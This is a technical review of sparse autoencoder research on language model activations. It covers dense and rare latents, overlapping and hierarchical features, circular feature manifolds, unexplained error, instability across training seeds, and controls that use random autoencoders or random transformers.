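Some dense latents have recognizable functions. Several track a token's position in its sentence, paragraph or text, which is always relevant to predicting the next token. In the last layer, 21 dense latents promote or suppress next tokens that start with a particular letter. These are 20% of the layer's dense latents, so the layer has about 105 dense latents, and on average at least 10 of those 105 fire on each token. But Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents they studied, and they suspect that some are noisy sums of sparse features.

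Dense features interfere little with recovering sparse ones. Even 105 dense directions span at most 105 of Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. A researcher who knows that subspace can remove it and look for sparse features in the remaining dimensions.

The dense features themselves are harder to recover, because sparsity no longer helps pick out their directions. If two features are always active and their values are independent and normally distributed, the activations form an elliptical cloud that many pairs of directions explain equally well, so the activations alone cannot identify the true pair. Sun and colleagues therefore warn that dense latents may span the right subspace without pointing along the directions the model uses.

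Most latents that fire on over 30% of tokens also have a partner pointing in nearly the opposite direction. A plausible reason is that the model stores one quantity that can be positive or negative, and the autoencoder needs two latents for it because latents can't be negative. Two opposite directions are linearly dependent, so a dictionary that contains them fails even the most lenient condition on directions. The model's own dictionary might satisfy that condition by using one direction with a signed value, but the theorems and generators that assume nonnegative values would not describe such a feature.

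### Rare features and the size of the dictionary

At the other extreme, some latents hardly ever fire. *Latent Terms* (2026) reports that autoencoders trained on search models, which turn texts into vectors, learn vocabularies whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, as word frequencies do. SynthSAEBench-16k has similar firing rates, but the theorems work poorly for them.

Peng and colleagues' theorem about dictionaries with too few latents guarantees recovery of a feature only if its firing rate exceeds a constant times the combined rate of all features beyond the m most common, where m is the number of latents. Suppose there are a million features, the i-th most common fires at a rate proportional to 1/i, and the dictionary has 131,072 latents. The features beyond the 131,072 most common then have a combined rate about twice that of the most common feature. If the unknown constant is set to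 one, the theorem does not guarantee recovery of any feature. With the same constant but rates proportional to 1/i², it would guarantee recovery of the 388 most common features.

This is a gap in the proof rather than evidence that recovery fails. In simulations by Peng and colleagues, dictionaries recovered many more features than the theorem guarantees. In toy experiments by Korznikov and colleagues, autoencoders recovered mostly frequent features and missed rare ones, which suggests that recovery declines gradually.

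The length of this tail in a language model is unknown, because new directions keep appearing as dictionaries grow. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compares GPT-2 dictionaries with 768 and 1,536 latents. Many latents in the larger dictionary closely matched one in the smaller dictionary, but 657 (43%) resembled none. Peng and colleagues saw the same pattern in embedding models, with dictionary sizes up to 131,072. Larger dictionaries contained about as many broad features as smaller ones, plus a longer tail of specific features.

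Peng and colleagues argue that a growing dictionary does more than split the same features into smaller pieces. They compare it with k-means clustering, which sorts the activations into a chosen number of groups. All the clusters became smaller as that number grew, whereas the broad latents remained as the dictionary grew. Splitting could still occur within the tail, so the number of latents could still exceed the number of features.

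The choice of text also affects which directions a dictionary learns. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries with 16,384 latents on different collections of text, and between 26% and 59% of the directions in one had a match in another. For principal component analysis, the share was at most 15%. The overlap supports the idea that the dictionaries find something in the model. But because the other directions depend on the text, a count of "the model's features" may only make sense for a given kind of text.

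### Overlap between learned directions

Two random directions in 768 dimensions, the width of the smallest GPT-2, have a cosine that averages zero and is typically about 0.04 in size. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* measured an average cosine of about 0.29 among latents active on the same GPT-2 activation. Many pairs were close to perpendicular, so others must overlap heavily. Random directions therefore describe this dictionary poorly, at least for latents that fire together.

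Interference between features adds up when their overlaps are mostly positive, but largely cancels when the overlaps are random. Suppose 21 features are active with equal strength and every pair has a cosine of 0.29. Projecting the activation onto one feature's direction then picks up interference from the other 20 equal to 5.8 times that feature's own strength (20 × 0.29), compared with about 0.16 times for random directions. A bias can remove the constant part of this interference but not the part that varies from token to token.

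The overlaps would be much less of a problem for a decoder that accounts for them. Given which 21 features were active, it could solve for all their strengths at once, and the result would be only 16% more sensitive to noise than it would be with perpendicular directions. Overlap of this size thus makes recovery gradually harder, mostly for simple encoders.

Some of the overlap may come from the autoencoder rather than the model. Peng and colleagues used the directions in their largest dictionary as stand-ins for true features and expressed the latents of smaller dictionaries as combinations of them. One latent in a dictionary of 2,048 was 0.85 times the direction for the prefix "ab" plus 0.36 times the direction for "a". Another was 0.84 times the direction for "ap" plus 0.34 times the direction for "a". If the three underlying directions were perpendicular, the shared "a" component would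 still give the two latents a cosine of about 0.12 (0.36 × 0.34), nearly seven times the typical size for random directions in that model's 3,072 dimensions.

Averages over a whole dictionary are also a poor check, because they hide small clusters. In a Gemma-2-2B dictionary with 32,768 random directions, the average absolute cosine between two directions would be 0.017. Giving every direction ten close neighbours with a cosine of 0.9 would raise that average by less than 2%.

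Some directions also dominate the activations as a whole. In the Gemma dictionaries that Sun and colleagues studied, one pair of opposite latents consistently reproduced most of the first principal component, the direction in which activations vary most. The other dense latents did not lie mainly in the top five components. The SynthSAEBench-16k generator adds a constant offset to its activations, but this does not reproduce a shared direction whose strength changes from token to token.

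### How correlated features come to overlap

The toy models of Elhage and colleagues mostly had independent features, and training kept their directions apart where possible. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained the same kind of network on real word statistics. Each of the 10,000 features was a common word, with a value of 1 if the word occurred in a passage of Wikipedia text and 0 if it didn't. The features were therefore known, and they were correlated as words are in real language.

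The network rebuilds word i from the reading

‖wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ

followed by a ReLU. With independent features, the sum in the middle is only noise. With correlated ones it can carry information. If "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, a positive overlap lets the presence of "December" help to rebuild "Christmas". Prieto and colleagues call this *constructive interference*.

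Projecting the data onto its d most important dimensions also lets the network use smaller weights. The projection takes a total squared length of only d, whereas giving each of n features its own direction of length one takes n. For 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, the projection's total is ten times smaller. Networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is common in language model training, therefore favour the projection if the features are correlated strongly enough.

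In the trained networks, words clustered by meaning, and the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order. Other researchers had found both patterns in language models. Clustering was strong with 200 dimensions, weakened with 800, and returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. Although the months overlapped, a linear decoder trained on the true values explained 98% of their variance, so overlap alone did not make these features unreadable.

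The network could hardly reconstruct the word "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input. In real passages, the network explained over half of the variance of "Beatles" and of the band members' surnames, and the other words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages containing "Beatles". The evidence for such a feature is spread over the words that usually accompany it. A sparse method looking for a separate direction for "Beatles" would therefore find only a weak one, and a monitor for the feature could miss it in unusual contexts.

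Prieto and colleagues studied a small autoencoder, not a language model, and the strength of the effect depended on the number of dimensions and on weight decay. Still, their results and the GPT-2 measurement together make the assumption of random directions hard to defend for related features, though it may still be reasonable for unrelated ones. Where directions cluster, the guarantees for random directions do not apply, so recovery is unproved. Recovery is impossible only when two permitted codes give exactly the same activation. Prieto and colleagues suggest using their setting as a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, which would test methods on directions that follow the correlations in the data, unlike those in SynthSAEBench-16k.

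### The 1/√n limit

The identifiability theorem of Chen and colleagues sets the strictest condition on co-occurrence, requiring every co-occurrence share to be far below 1/√n. For the Gemma dictionaries with n = 73,728 latents, 1/√n is 0.37%, so each feature must be active on far fewer than about 1 in 270 of any other feature's tokens.

Simple counting nearly rules this out. On a typical token where feature i is active, about k − 1 other features are active too. Even if these activations were spread evenly over all the other features, each of those features would be active on a share (k − 1)/(n − 1) of feature i's tokens. That is 0.11% at an L0 of 80, 0.22% at 160 and 0.43% at 320. Even with no correlation between features, the condition can therefore hold only if k is far below √n, which is about 270.

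Dense features exceed the limit by much more. A feature that fires on 10% of tokens, independently of all other features, is active on 10% of the tokens where any other feature fires, which is 27 times the limit. Even some quite specific latents fire too often. For example, Sun and colleagues list a latent that affects next tokens starting with "br" and fires on 0.6% of tokens.

*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) defines the same share for latents, as one of several statistics for predicting what else changes when someone steers a model with a latent. Researchers could check a dictionary directly by computing the largest share over all pairs, which is the number the theorem restricts.

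A symmetric measure of co-activation can be low even when one feature never fires without another. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) uses a measure that divides the average product of two latents' activations by the square root of the product of their mean squares. Suppose a child feature fires on 0.01% of tokens, always with a parent that fires on 1%, and both have the same fixed strength whenever they fire. The parent is active on 100% of the tokens where the child fires, but the symmetric measure is only 0.1. The paper also proves that co-activation and the cosine between decoder directions can vary independently, even with perfect reconstruction. A dictionary of nearly perpendicular directions can therefore badly violate the co-occurrence condition.

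Recovery can succeed even when the condition is violated. Chen and colleagues' training theorem also assumes low co-occurrence, but they say recovery may still succeed when the theorem's conditions aren't met. In their toy data, recovery fell sharply near the limit. However, the best autoencoders still do well on SynthSAEBench-16k, which violates the condition by a wide margin.

### Parents and children

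A child feature that fires only with its parent has a co-occurrence share of 100%, which is √n times the limit, or about 270 times for the Gemma dictionaries. Such pairs seem to be common. Peng and colleagues looked at which latents fire together in a dictionary of 131,072 latents for a Google embedding model, and extracted 114,762 parent–child pairs. One chain runs from food to potatoes to hash browns. That model's vectors represent whole texts, so features may occur together more often in them than on single tokens in a language model.

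Absorption instead lowers measured co-activation, because it stops the parent's latent from firing on tokens where the child's latent fires. Low co-activation between latents can therefore result from the hierarchy a researcher is testing for.

Peng and colleagues prove that a hierarchy need not prevent recovery of when features fire. Their theorem covers families with one parent and two children, provided that the family is common enough and the dictionary's error is close to the lowest possible. It does not promise the right directions. Let p and c be the directions of parent and child, with strengths x and y. For any λ ≥ 0,

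xp + yc = (x + λy)p + y(c − λp)

Both decompositions have two active features, and each feature fires on the same samples in both, so the activations can't determine whether the child's direction is c or c − λp. If p and c are perpendicular and λ = 1, the two candidate directions have a cosine of only 0.71, so a latent could detect the child perfectly and still fail a test based on cosines. If the child also fires whenever its parent does, as in the always-together example, even the theorem's guarantee about firing no longer holds.

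In practice, hierarchies made broader features harder to detect, by an amount that depended on the autoencoder's settings. In a dictionary with 512 latents, the latent for the prefix "a" fired on 96% of the inputs starting with "ab". With 2,048 latents, it fired on only 24% of them, because a separate latent fired on "ab" instead. Detection of "a" improved again in much larger dictionaries, as Peng and colleagues' theory predicts.

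Those larger dictionaries also had more active latents per text, up to 128 instead of 32. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries as many active latents as the largest ones had, the dip disappeared. So the failure came mainly from allowing too few latents to fire, a setting researchers can change, rather than from the hierarchy alone.

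## Whether activations are sums of fixed directions

Overlapping, correlated and hierarchical features all fit the equation a = Wx, in which each feature has one fixed direction and only its strength changes. The recovery theorems assume this equation with at most a little noise, and nearly every generator of planted data uses it. The equation fails for a language model if some features need more than one direction, or if a large part of the activations can't be reproduced by any sparse sum. Even if the equation holds, a language model may not have a single correct dictionary, which planted data have by construction.

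### Circles for days and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for features with more than one dimension. They grouped an autoencoder's decoder directions by cosine similarity and reconstructed the activations from one group at a time. For some groups, the reconstructed activations formed a circle, with the days of the week or the months of the year in order around it.

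A circle is not one direction with a varying strength. But it lies in a plane, so two perpendicular directions u and v are enough to write every point on it:

cos(θ)u + sin(θ)v

The circle is therefore still linear in the sense that it fits in a small linear subspace, as Engels and colleagues point out. But the two coefficients are not separate features. Neither identifies the day by itself, and their squares add up to one, so the value of each restricts the other.

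The models also use these circles. Mistral correctly completed 31 of 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", and 125 of 144 similar prompts about months. The researchers moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day.

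### How autoencoders cover a circle

Four latents are enough to reconstruct any point in a plane, including those on a circle. But *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) reports that when autoencoders were trained on points from a circle with an L1 penalty, adding latents kept lowering the loss until there were dozens, each firing on a short arc.

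Adding latents always lowers the L1 penalty a little, even though four are enough to reconstruct every point on a circle perfectly. Suppose m latents point in evenly spaced directions, and the autoencoder rebuilds each point on a circle of radius 1 from the two nearest latents. The L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of the latents' strengths, which averages tan(π/m)/(π/m). This average is 1.27 for 4 latents, 1.05 for 8 and 1.006 for 24.

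These extra latents could leave fewer for rarer features. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, the most common feature was a *manifold*, a curved shape such as a circle, and all the others were single directions. When extra latents lowered the manifold's loss slowly enough, the best allocation of 100 million latents put 97 million on the manifold and represented only 3 million features.

Michaud and colleagues do not know whether this happens in language models, and one of their experiments suggests that it may not. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, extra latents soon stopped helping. A likely reason is that a latent fires when the reading along its direction passes a threshold, and that reading depends on distance as well as angle. For example, a point at distance 2, 60 degrees from the latent's direction, gives the same reading as a point at distance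 1 directly along it. Engels and colleagues report that the real weekday circle does vary in radius.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) replaces the linear equation with a more general model, in which an activation is a sum of points, one from each of a few active manifolds. The set of all such sums is a *Minkowski sum*. The paper credits the model to several earlier works, including one by Fel and others. If every manifold is a ray from the origin, the model reduces to a = Wx.

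Researchers planted 48 manifolds, including circles, spheres and spirals, in 128 dimensions. When about four latents were active per sample, autoencoders used a small group of latents for each manifold. When more were active, many redundant latents fired for every point. Autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B resembled the second case, because rebuilding a known manifold took far more latents than it has dimensions. For calendar years, most of these autoencoders had some latents that fired on every tenth year and others that tracked the decade. Someone who inspected only a latent of the first kind would learn about a year's final digit and could easily miss that the model represents years as an ordered sequence.

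### Circles from one-dimensional features

In Prieto and colleagues' network, correlations alone caused twelve separate month features to form a circle. A circle in a language model could therefore consist of ordinary one-dimensional features with overlapping directions.

Engels and colleagues' test for multi-dimensional features does not exclude this. It checks whether a rotation can separate the points into independent coordinates or put many of them on one line. If seven equally common points lie on a circle, no line contains more than two of them. The set looks impossible to split, even if each point is a separate feature with its own direction.

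The two readings differ on whether points between the days have a meaning. If the circle is continuous, a point between Monday and Tuesday should mean something like "late on Monday". Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "very late on Monday" shifted Mistral's activation towards Tuesday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) repeated this test on Llama-3.1-8B and found that clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused similar shifts.

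The researchers then pushed the activation halfway towards the next day, which changed the model's predicted departure time for a train by less than 0.02 hours. An equally strong push outside the plane of the circle changed it by one to two hours. In about 33,000 excerpts of web text, the activations formed seven clusters after they subtracted the shift that context causes equally for all seven days.

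Prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday" moved the activation towards the centre of the circle but kept it in line with one of the days, so they did not produce activations between the two days either. A one-dimensional feature with varying strength would behave this way.

Weekdays are therefore better described as seven directions than as one continuous feature. But days are discrete, and continuous concepts such as colour or temperature may behave differently. Bhalla and colleagues found that Llama's outputs changed smoothly when they steered it between values of such concepts. They saw the same for weekdays, though, and Gupta and colleagues found that steering close to the output can look smooth even when steering in an early layer changes the output in steps.

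Treating each day of the week as its own one-dimensional feature also does not make the recovery theorems apply. Seven evenly spaced directions in a plane have a cosine of 0.62 with their neighbours, and any three of them are linearly dependent. Monday and Wednesday together, each with strength 1, give the same point as Tuesday with strength 1.25. A point in the plane determines which days are active, and how strongly, only if at most one day is active at a time.

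### The unexplained remainder

Sparse autoencoders leave part of every activation unexplained, which researchers call *dark matter*. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the error a − â of several hundred public autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They fitted a linear map from the activation to the error, which explained 15% to 72% of the error's variance, depending on the autoencoder. Another linear fit usually explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length.

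Missing features would produce *linear error*, the part that the map predicts. If a feature has no latent, its direction appears in the error whenever the feature is active, and a linear map can approximately recover it. Wider dictionaries had less linear error, as expected. The rest, *nonlinear error*, stayed about constant in middle layers as dictionaries grew at a fixed L0. If that trend continues, widening the dictionary will not eliminate it.

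Nonlinear error can arise even when every feature is a single direction. Suppose a latent switches on only when its feature is stronger than 1. The error then grows with the feature's strength up to 1 and drops to zero beyond it, which no linear map can reproduce. To test whether encoders cause the error, Engels and colleagues replaced them with a search for the best code for each sample. Unexplained variance fell by 3% to 5%, but the nonlinear part hardly changed. The encoder is therefore probably not the main cause, though wrong decoder directions could be.

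They also trained a new autoencoder on each kind of error. The one for nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for linear error, and its latents were slightly harder to describe. Differences this small are weak evidence that the two kinds of error have different origins.

Some of the remainder is certainly ordinary features that the dictionary lacks. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares general autoencoders for Gemma-2-9B with autoencoders trained only on clinical text. On clinical text, the specialized autoencoders left a smaller error, and less of that error was linearly predictable.

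The remainder can also be much larger than the usual score suggests. Language models have *massive activations*, extremely large values in a few dimensions, which can put most of the variance along a single direction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. If the dominant direction holds a share w of the variance and the autoencoder reproduces it almost perfectly, the unexplained share of the other variance is about 1/(1 − w) times the unexplained share of the total. For Qwen, that factor is about 890.

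Recovery theorems tolerate noise, but the harm it does depends on its direction. An activation in 2,304 dimensions might contain 100 equally strong, nearly perpendicular features, each about 10% as long as the activation. If an autoencoder leaves 15% of the variance unexplained, the error is about 39% as long as the activation. If that error were random noise, its component along any one feature would be about 0.8% of the activation's length, or 8% of the feature's strength. If it pointed along one feature, it would distort that feature's reading by nearly four times the feature's strength.

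The real errors are not random in this sense, so typical-case results for random noise do not apply to them, and the worst-case bounds are too loose to be useful. Larger autoencoders mostly fail on the same tokens as smaller ones, and both kinds of error worsen the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

### Evidence for the linear picture

Engels and colleagues also report evidence that activations are sums of directions. If features are nearly perpendicular, an activation's squared length is about x₁² + … + xₙ². If each feature also has about the same strength whenever it is active, xᵢ² is proportional to xᵢ, so a linear map can predict the squared length from the activation. For real activations, a linear map predicted it almost perfectly.

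The test has another possible explanation, however. Write the activation as a = c + v, where c is the average activation and v is what varies. The squared length is then

‖c‖² + 2c·v + ‖v‖²

The first two terms are linear for any v. If c is long compared with v, they dominate and the prediction succeeds even without features. The result is consistent with the linear picture but does not strongly favour it.

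Another argument for fixed directions is that clear exceptions seem rare. Engels, Michaud and colleagues ranked 1,000 groups of GPT-2 latents by how hard they were to split, and the circles for days, months and years came 9th, 28th and 15th. They found few other groups they could interpret, and they don't know whether few exist or their method missed them. The method may have missed some because it relied on cosines between decoder directions. In tests by Bhalla and colleagues, these cosines were a poor guide to which latents covered the same manifold, whereas statistics on which latents fire together worked well.

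In the weekday results, too, an apparent exception turned out to look mostly one-dimensional. This evidence supports the view that many features are close to single directions and that their contributions add up, but the theorems also require a small remainder.

### Dictionaries that change with the seed

Autoencoders trained on the same language model often learn different dictionaries even when they differ only in their random starting values, or *seeds*. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose compared such runs on Llama-3-8B in 2025 and found about 30% of features in common, according to Delisle and Tan. Song and colleagues got a more favourable result on Pythia-160M, where matched latents from two TopK runs had an average cosine of 0.80. The average was 0.51 for latents that fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens and 0.96 for those that fired most often. For some types of autoencoder, agreement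 was still rising when training ended, so low agreement may partly reflect short training.

Delisle and Tan found that the latents that matter most can be the least reproducible. They ranked latents by how much the model's loss rose when they set each one to zero, and counted a latent as matched if another run had a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about half of all latents.

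They trace this to the dominant direction that massive activations create. Call it v, let u be perpendicular to it, and suppose an activation contains v with strength s. One latent along v can reproduce this part with strength s. So can two latents along ½v + 0.87u and ½v − 0.87u, each with strength s, because their u components cancel. TopK does not penalize strength, so both solutions have the same loss if there are enough active latents to spare. Different seeds lead to different pairs. Setting one latent of a pair to zero leaves a large error along u, which makes the latent look important.

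An L1 penalty breaks the tie because it is 2s for the pair and s for the single latent. Adding a small penalty to TopK raised the share of top latents that recurred in GPT-2 from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in reconstruction or L0. The data had therefore determined the dominant direction, and the disagreement came from the training loss. But this does not explain most of the instability, because only 44% to 68% of all latents recurred when Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training.

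Bhalla and colleagues suggest that some disagreement between runs comes from manifolds, since two runs can place their latents at different angles on the same circle. On a circle, this effect is too small to explain the disagreement. If each run has eight evenly spaced latents, every latent has a partner within 22.5 degrees, a cosine of at least 0.92. With four latents, the cosine is still at least 0.71, which is enough to count as shared. Manifolds with more dimensions allow larger mismatches. If each run has six latents along the axes of a three-dimensional space, the best cosine can be as low as 0.58.

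### Canonical units

Some researchers hoped that autoencoders would find *canonical units*, which Song and colleagues define as unique, complete and atomic. The results so far count against all three properties. Dictionaries change with the seed, so they are not unique. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) shows that larger dictionaries contain directions that smaller ones lack, so the smaller ones are not complete. A second autoencoder split the "Einstein" latent into parts, so that latent was not atomic.

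This is a strong case against treating any particular dictionary as canonical, but a weaker one against the existence of canonical features. SynthSAEBench's planted features are canonical by construction, yet a narrow dictionary can't include them all, and a wider one would include some that the narrow one lacks.

### Attempts at reproducible training

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) makes three changes to TopK to try to make training reproducible. It allows latents to be negative, penalizes overlap between directions that are active together, and replaces the one-step encoder with a five-step one. It tests each version on 4,096 planted directions in 768 dimensions and on activations from Pythia-160M. Agreement in the table is the average absolute cosine between matched latents from two runs.

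| Autoencoder | Error, planted data | Agreement, planted data | Error, Pythia | Agreement, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.61 | 0.166 | 0.81 |
| With negative values | 0.318 | 0.94 | 0.177 | 0.87 |
| With overlap penalty too | 0.318 | 0.93 | 0.179 | 0.86 |
| With five-step encoder too | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.148 | 0.80 |

The complete method was almost perfectly reproducible on planted data. On Pythia, it had the lowest error, but its results were slightly less consistent across runs than plain TopK's. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to difficulties in training. Pythia's activations may instead lack a single, sharply defined sparse dictionary, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

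Plain TopK has the opposite pattern, with more agreement on Pythia than on planted data, where the right answer is known. The planted features often had negative strengths, which TopK latents can't represent, so a dictionary with one latent per feature was too small. Allowing negative values reduced the error on planted data but slightly increased it on Pythia. This suggests that most of Pythia's features don't take negative values the way the planted ones did, and that part of the improvement on planted data came from matching how that data was generated.

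Nelson and colleagues also measured whether two runs activate matching latents on the same input, and found that for plain TopK on Pythia, the latents active in both runs made up only 40% of those active in either. They also prove that even a perfectly stable dictionary can allow different codes with equally good reconstructions. A monitor that depends on when a latent fires could therefore behave differently after retraining, even if the latent's direction stayed the same.

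Even perfect agreement between runs would not prove that the features are right, since separate runs can share the same error. In Delisle and Tan's comparison, 95% to 100% of the top latents recurred in autoencoders with an L1 penalty, but that penalty favours absorption.

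## Controls and models with partly known features

Several tests fall between synthetic data, where researchers know every feature, and a language model, where they know none. In some, researchers randomize part of the autoencoder or the language model and see which scores drop. In others, they use trained networks for which they know some of the features, such as the position of every piece on a chessboard.

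### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues examined four scores that researchers use on language models in place of recovery: explained variance, interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. For *interpretability*, a language model writes a short description of a latent from the texts that activate it most, and a second model uses the description to guess which of 100 other texts activate it. Half of the 100 activate it, so random guessing scores 0.5. *Sparse probing* picks the latent that best separates texts with and without some concept, such as positive sentiment, and trains a classifier on that latent alone. *Causal editing* replaces some latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" to make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The editing score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the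 other facts stay the same.

They then trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with some parts held at or near random values:

- A *frozen decoder* keeps its random directions throughout training, while the encoder learns as usual.
- A *frozen encoder* keeps its random weights, so training can change only the thresholds and the decoder.
- A *soft-frozen decoder* can learn, but each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

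According to the paper's summary, the constrained autoencoders come close to fully trained ones on reconstruction (0.79 against 0.85), interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). No single constrained autoencoder achieves all four scores. The reconstruction and editing scores come from the one with a soft-frozen decoder, and the probing score comes from the one with a fully frozen decoder. The table gives averages over three runs for BatchTopK autoencoders with an L0 of 160, trained on layer 12 of Gemma.

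| | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Some of these gaps are larger than they look, because an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, not zero. It would always fail to change the intended fact and always leave the others alone. The frozen decoder's gain over that baseline is only a quarter of the trained autoencoder's. In Llama, one frozen autoencoder explained none of the variance and scored at chance on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained one. The editing test therefore can't distinguish good autoencoders from bad ones in that model.

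Interpretability and probing scores depend only on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. Freezing the decoder is a weak control for these scores because the encoder can still learn. Freezing the encoder is a stricter control, and only about 30% of the latents then scored above 0.7 on interpretability. The probing score was 0.64, which is still well above chance. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, because some of its tens of thousands of random latents will match a concept by luck.

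The frozen decoder in the table is also only partly random. Korznikov and colleagues drew its directions to match the covariance of real activations, so they tend to lie where activations vary most. When the directions are drawn uniformly instead, explained variance falls from 0.57 to 0.43, but probing and editing results hardly change.

The trained autoencoders were significantly better than the controls in all 30 comparisons of explained variance and in 41 of 60 comparisons of probing and editing. The other 19 comparisons are weak evidence that random parts do equally well, because they had only three runs each. The controls show that a probing score near 0.7 or an editing score near 0.73 is poor evidence that an autoencoder has learned the right directions.

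### How far a soft-frozen decoder can move

Korznikov and colleagues describe the soft-frozen decoder as making "vanishingly small adjustments" to random directions. But a cosine of 0.8 allows a turn of 37 degrees. Suppose a latent starts at v and a feature's direction w is perpendicular to it. The latent can move to

0.8v + 0.6w

which has a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so 0.6 is far from random. With 73,728 latents to choose from, the one that starts closest to a given feature has a cosine of about 0.09 with it and can reach 0.67.

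Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any latent can match a given feature exactly is below 10⁻³¹⁵. The calculation is correct, but a latent can be useful for reconstruction or editing without an exact match. The constraint is also much looser in spaces with few dimensions. In their 100-dimensional synthetic data, the closest of 3,200 latents could reach a cosine of about 0.84 with a given feature, above their recovery threshold of 0.8.

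They also tried tighter limits. At a limit of 0.95, a direction can turn by only 18 degrees and reach a cosine of 0.31 with a feature perpendicular to its starting point. The editing score was still 0.68 and explained variance 0.69. When uniformly drawn directions were frozen, the scores were 0.56 and 0.43. The first 18 degrees of movement therefore account for about 75% of the gain in editing score from training the decoder, and about 60% of the gain in explained variance.

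Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the scores are too lenient. Alternatively, a small turn towards a real feature may be enough to produce most of the score. The scores don't show which explanation is right, because neither the starting directions nor the trained ones can be compared with the model's true features.

### Transformers with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead. They trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on partly or fully randomised copies of these models. In some copies, they replaced every weight with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the original weights. In others, they kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input,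 and randomised the rest. Other copies used Pythia's weights from before training.

Descriptions of the latents were often about as accurate for the randomised models as for the trained ones, especially at larger sizes. Reconstruction scores were also often similar. The descriptions' accuracy dropped to near chance only in a further control that gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector.

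This control suggests that random models do so well because they still give each token a recognisable representation. An autoencoder can therefore learn a latent for "Paris" or for a comma, and a description of that latent will be accurate. To check this, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity spread across tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, as expected if latents there represented more abstract properties, while in randomised models latents mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

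There is also a simple mathematical reason why random weights preserve sparse structure. If the input to a layer is a = Wx, with a sparse code x, multiplying it by any matrix M gives

Ma = (MW)x

The code is the same and only the directions have changed. A random nonlinear network may also create sparse structure. When Heap and colleagues passed planted features through one, its outputs were only slightly easier to reconstruct sparsely than its outputs for unstructured random inputs. They leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

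So a description of a latent can be accurate without being evidence that the model learned anything. Showing that a latent tracks a more abstract property requires ruling out simpler explanations one by one. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* tests latents that fire more on reasoning than on ordinary text. Across 22 combinations of models, layers and datasets, between 45% and 90% of these latents fired when the researchers inserted a few associated words into text that contained no reasoning. For the remaining latents, a language model wrote non-reasoning texts that activated them and paraphrases of reasoning that did not.

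Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, compares each latent with a statistical control, an artificial copy that has similar correlations with the other latents but no link of its own to the label. For sentiment in film reviews, 129 of 512 frequently active latents in Pythia-70M outperformed their copies by enough to pass. Enkhbayar calls the other 75% noise or spurious correlations, but a latent that represents dates well would also fail this test. The method can support a claim that a latent is relevant to a task, but it doesn't test whether the latent matches a feature.

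### Chess and Othello

Board games offer a trained network together with a list of things it should represent. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used two small transformers with 512 dimensions. One was trained to predict moves in 16 million human chess games, and the other in 20 million random games of Othello, in which players place discs and flip their opponent's. Neither model received board positions as input, but supervised probes can read the position from their activations. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) notes that earlier studies changed Othello models' next moves by editing this internal board. Those results are evidence that the models use the information, and generators that only add vectors can't provide that kind of evidence.

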